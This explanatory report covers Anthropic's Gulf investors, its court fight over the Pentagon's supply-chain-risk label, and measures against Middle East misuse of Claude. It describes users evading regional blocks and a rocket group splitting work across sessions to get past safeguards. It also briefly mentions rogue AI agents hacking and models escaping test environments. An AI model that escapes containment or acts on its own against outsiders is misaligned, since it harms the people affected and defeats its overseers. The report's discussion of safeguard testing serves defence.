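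MGX told Bloomberg that its stake in Anthropic showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close of trading on 19 November, meaning that the shares it still held had risen in value by that amount. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). MGX therefore probably owned more than 1% of the company, since its stake must be worth more than the gain. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) noted that the listing came as an Emirati delegation was trying to deepen its engagement with US companies.

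#### What the shares allow investors to do

Amodei planned to offer Gulf investors only narrow, purely financial deals so that they would have no leverage over the technology, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. The terms of MGX's and Qatar's investments would show whether Anthropic succeeded, but the main public evidence is its voting structure.

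Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a structure that gives outside shareholders little formal power. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, carry none. A fund with a few per cent of the shares could not outvote the founders, whichever class it held.

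Investors can also have influence without votes if a company expects to need their money again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion in cash but roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, and expected Anthropic to need more. Revenue will cover some of that. Now that Anthropic can also sell shares on the stock market, it depends less on any single fund than it did in 2025.

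### Why Anthropic took the money

Amodei estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay among the leading AI developers without some of it. Anthropic has long argued that a company worried about AI's dangers can do more good if it is among those leaders. On that view, refusing the money would leave less careful companies leading the industry.

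Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei acknowledged that taking funding from authoritarian regimes would "enrich dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The article contrasted this with his earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

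MGX described its investment more favorably, saying the money would expand the computing capacity available for Claude and support research on safety and on how AI models produce their answers.

#### The Intercept's criticism

In June 2026 the US news site The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) responded to a policy paper that Anthropic had published in May. The policy paper argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and described how the Chinese Communist Party uses the technology to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack other countries. It did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic.

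Biddle also argued that the United States uses AI for some of the same purposes, including military and intelligence work. People in Tehran, he argued, might doubt that American leadership in AI makes the world safer. He concluded that Anthropic was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

Anthropic could answer that its paper was about who builds and controls the most advanced AI. MGX can profit from Claude without deciding what Claude does, while a Chinese lab under Communist Party pressure might have to build what the party wants. Anthropic also disclosed MGX's investment in its May funding announcement.

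That answer addresses control better than profit. If the danger is that AI strengthens authoritarian governments, a $20 billion gain for a fund linked to the Abu Dhabi state also strengthens one of them. Readers can easily miss MGX in a long list of investors, especially if they don't know who is behind it. Anthropic also refuses to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership, which shows that it regards ownership as a risk in other circumstances.

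#### Accusing an investor's government

Sergie and others reported that Anthropic had linked the covert influence campaign to the UAE, accusing officials of that country's government. Anthropic had already taken money linked to the UAE state, whose national security adviser chairs MGX.

The shareholding doesn't show that MGX or Sheikh Tahnoun knew about the campaign. Anthropic's published description names no officials, and one government office may not know what another is doing. There is no public evidence that the investment got the Emirati operator an account or gentler treatment. Claude is available in the UAE anyway, and Anthropic banned this user as it did the others.

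The case is some evidence that Gulf investment doesn't stop Anthropic from publicly accusing Gulf governments. Anthropic named the UAE about two months before it sold shares to the public, when a quarrel with a large investor would have been inconvenient. MGX bought more shares in November, so the accusation doesn't seem to have damaged the relationship. Either the two sides kept business and politics separate, or Abu Dhabi didn't consider the accusation serious enough to give up a profitable investment.

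But one disclosure can't show how Anthropic handles every such case. If Anthropic dropped or softened a case about the UAE or Qatar, the public would probably not find out. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by publishing the terms of its agreements with Gulf funds and having an independent reviewer examine cases that involve investors' governments.

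## How have governments responded to Claude as a security question?

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk in early 2026, six months before the threat report, in a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic would not let US forces use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Foreign misuse of Claude played no visible part in that decision and came up in Washington only in September, when lawmakers were already arguing about other dangers of AI.

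### Claude in the US armed forces

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

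Anthropic gave the US military looser terms than the public. By January 2026, the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic would therefore probably have allowed an American analyst to study Iran's navy with Claude, although the Iran-linked user who studied the US Navy broke its rules.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits it kept. It could not see what military users typed, and the monitoring software in Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. The company found the rocket group in Yemen by investigating accounts on its own service. It could not have investigated a military user that way, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

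### Claude in the war with Iran

US Central Command used Claude in the first strikes on Iran, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Pakistan's The News International, in *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), relayed a Washington Post story that linked Claude to the Maven Smart System, the software behind the first day's 1,000 strikes.

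Maven greatly increased the pace of the bombing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what US forces could have managed before they had the system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

It is much less clear how much of this Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before chatbots existed, and Claude seems to have coordinated Maven's other parts and made them easier to use, without recommending targets itself. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's "target identification", unless the phrase meant helping analysts search for targets. The Soufan Center (2026), a security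 research group, noted that the details were not public. The strike figures therefore measure what Maven did and can't show how much slower the campaign would have been without Claude.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab illustrates the difficulty. According to Defense One, the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If so, the mistake was in the target data before anyone used AI to process it. But Defense One argued that Maven let planners work faster than they could check the data. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but this gives civilians little protection if those people have no time to check the data.

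Both sides may have used Claude during the war, because the Iran-linked user could have been compiling the naval handbooks at the time.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff. It asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

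Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Anthropic therefore considered "lawful" too weak a limit, while the Pentagon considered it the only proper one because elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to make military decisions. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

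On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

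Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

#### What "supply chain risk" means

Congress created the designation by law after worries about sabotage through imported technology. The law defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system, for example by hiding an unwanted function in its software. The Soufan Center wrote that the government had previously applied the designation only to non-US companies.

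Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the model could contain hidden biases, and that Anthropic had become "hostile" in the press. In the court's account of the memo, Michael did not mention foreign users getting past Claude's safeguards.

Michael made a better argument in September, when he told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whoever made it. A military that builds a single company's AI into its systems becomes dependent on that company's terms. But it can solve that problem by using several suppliers, which doesn't require punishing one of them.

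### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
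| Main reason | Unlawful retaliation for criticism; no sign of likely sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |
| Next step | Michael said the label still applied | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In examining the sabotage claim, the California court found that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also found that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. The government had also kept dealing with the company. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later began working with Anthropic on Mythos.

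The court concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

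The appeals court had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the label during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government". Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision.

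The two courts seem to have disagreed about what kind of risk counts. The California court looked for a reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The majority in Washington let Hegseth judge the dangers of a new technology, and under that approach a supplier could be a risk without intending harm.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take up the case, because that court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

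#### The Pentagon without Claude

On 10 September, the day Anthropic published the threat report, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work to other models and had moved the Maven work months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

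Michael also said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He and Sankar both had reasons to describe the switch as painless. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, though the official blamed this more on missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, than on the models. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy Claude again.

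### Washington after the threat report

The threat report appeared in a week when Washington was focused on fears that AI could cause human extinction. Basu reported that a bipartisan group of House members wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess until Congress acted on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Trump dismissed the extinction fears and said the greater danger was losing the AI race to China. Basu named no lawmaker who had cited the Yemeni or naval case, and there seems to have been no public letter or hearing in Congress devoted to either.

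Other reporters traced the pressure for new rules to different events. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) pointed to illegal hacking by rogue AI agents and to warnings from people inside the industry. Combs mentioned the resignations of senior researchers and models that had escaped their test environments. People gave the orders in the Middle East cases, so a law written to control rogue AI may do little about them.

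Three US measures of that autumn could still affect foreign misuse.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer, so the threat report probably didn't cause it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Because the FTC protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, it could examine whether Anthropic's safeguards work as advertised, including the ones that the rocket group got past. But it has no particular expertise in foreign weapons programmes and isn't responsible for stopping them.

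On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them, including Anthropic, later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors could review Anthropic's account of the Middle East cases, which has not been independently reviewed, but whether they will look at misuse depends partly on minimum standards due in January 2027.

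The main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by early December. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. This liability covers a model that hacks a company on its own better than one that writes rocket software at a user's request.

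Early coverage contains little about regulators in the Middle East. Combs, writing in Abu Dhabi's The National the day after publication, discussed the US Congress and no Gulf authority, but one day is too soon to draw conclusions. Regulators in the region would also be in an awkward position, because Anthropic linked some of the misuse to governments there. An Emirati agency would find it much harder to investigate senior officials of its own state than a fraudster who used Claude.

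### Which measures would have changed these cases?

Governments could require AI companies to check identities, report misuse, block certain regions or submit models for testing. The table compares how each requirement would probably have affected the Middle East cases.

| Measure | Where it might have helped | Where it would have done little | Cost to ordinary users in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
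| Identity checks for everyone | Rocket group; Iranian security units; spyware developer | Emirati operator; Istanbul company; S2T | Loss of anonymity; exclusion of people without papers |
| A duty to report misuse | Profiles of people in Israel; Uyghurs in Syria; MEK-linked campaign | Anything Anthropic had not yet detected | Private conversations may reach a government |
| Wider regional blocks | Emirati operator, for a time | Users in Yemen and Iran, who were already blocked | Loss of Claude for whole countries |
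| Government testing | Rocket group, if testers examined the safeguards over many sessions | Propaganda and ordinary programming | Small, unless it leads to stricter filters |

#### Identity checks

Anthropic checks identity only when an account shows signs of abuse. A law could require a check before anyone uses Claude. The rocket group would then have needed an identity document from a country where Anthropic offers Claude, and the two Iranian security units would have needed 16. A state agency could probably borrow or forge them. The spyware developer, who relied on free accounts, might have had more trouble getting them.

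Identity checks would harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A Saudi who asks Claude about leaving Islam, or an Emirati who asks about a jailed relative, would have to link their passport to the conversation. Hackers could steal the records, and a government could demand them. Checking only suspicious accounts would spare most of these people, but a malicious user may already have what they wanted by the time their account looks suspicious.

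#### A duty to report

Banks in many countries must report suspicious payments. AI companies could have a similar duty when they find, for example, a weapons programme or a list of people for a security service to watch.

A legal duty to report would not have prevented the rocket test, because nobody noticed the activity in time to report it. It would have changed less in the Yemeni and naval cases than in others, since Anthropic says it told governments about both. In five of the eleven cases, including the profiles of people in Israel, the company did not say whether it had told anyone. A legal duty would also set a deadline, which matters when people on a list could be in danger.

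It would be difficult to decide who should receive reports of misuse. If the UAE had required Anthropic to report misuse there to the Emirati authorities, the company would have had to hand the covert influence case to the government whose officials it suspected. A duty to tell only US agencies would avoid that, but an engineer in Cairo whose harmless drone project triggered a misuse alert could end up in an American intelligence file. Limiting the duty to cases that an investigator has confirmed would reduce such mistakes.

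#### Limits by region

Regional blocks were already in force in Yemen and Iran, but the users got around them. The blocks were still useful after Anthropic detected the users, because it could ban someone for using Claude from Sanaa without having to prove what the software was for.

Extending the block to the UAE would have forced the Emirati operator to hide their location, as users in Iran already did. That is a small obstacle, and millions of residents would have lost access. Controls on the most advanced models, such as the US export controls of June 2026, restrict the public less, but they would not have changed any of these cases because the users worked with weaker models.

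#### Government testing

Most proposals for government testing focus on what a model can do. A tester could have found that Claude writes flight software, but many human programmers do too, and a government would be unlikely to block a widely used model for that. It would have even less reason to block one for translating Arabic or building web pages, which made up much of the work in the surveillance cases.

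Testing the safeguards would have been more useful. Officials could hire engineers to pose as a weapons group, spread a rocket project over dozens of sessions and see how long the company took to notice. This might have exposed the weakness the group in Yemen used. It would also do little harm to people in the region, provided the company responded by improving detection and not simply by refusing more engineering requests.

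Giving the same officials the power to block a model is riskier. The California court found that the government had used one national security power to punish Anthropic for its opinions, and the appeals court upheld the use of another. A future administration could fail a model because it disliked the company rather than because the model was dangerous. Congress could make that harder by requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting the company challenge them before a ban takes effect. The California court said Anthropic should have had that chance.
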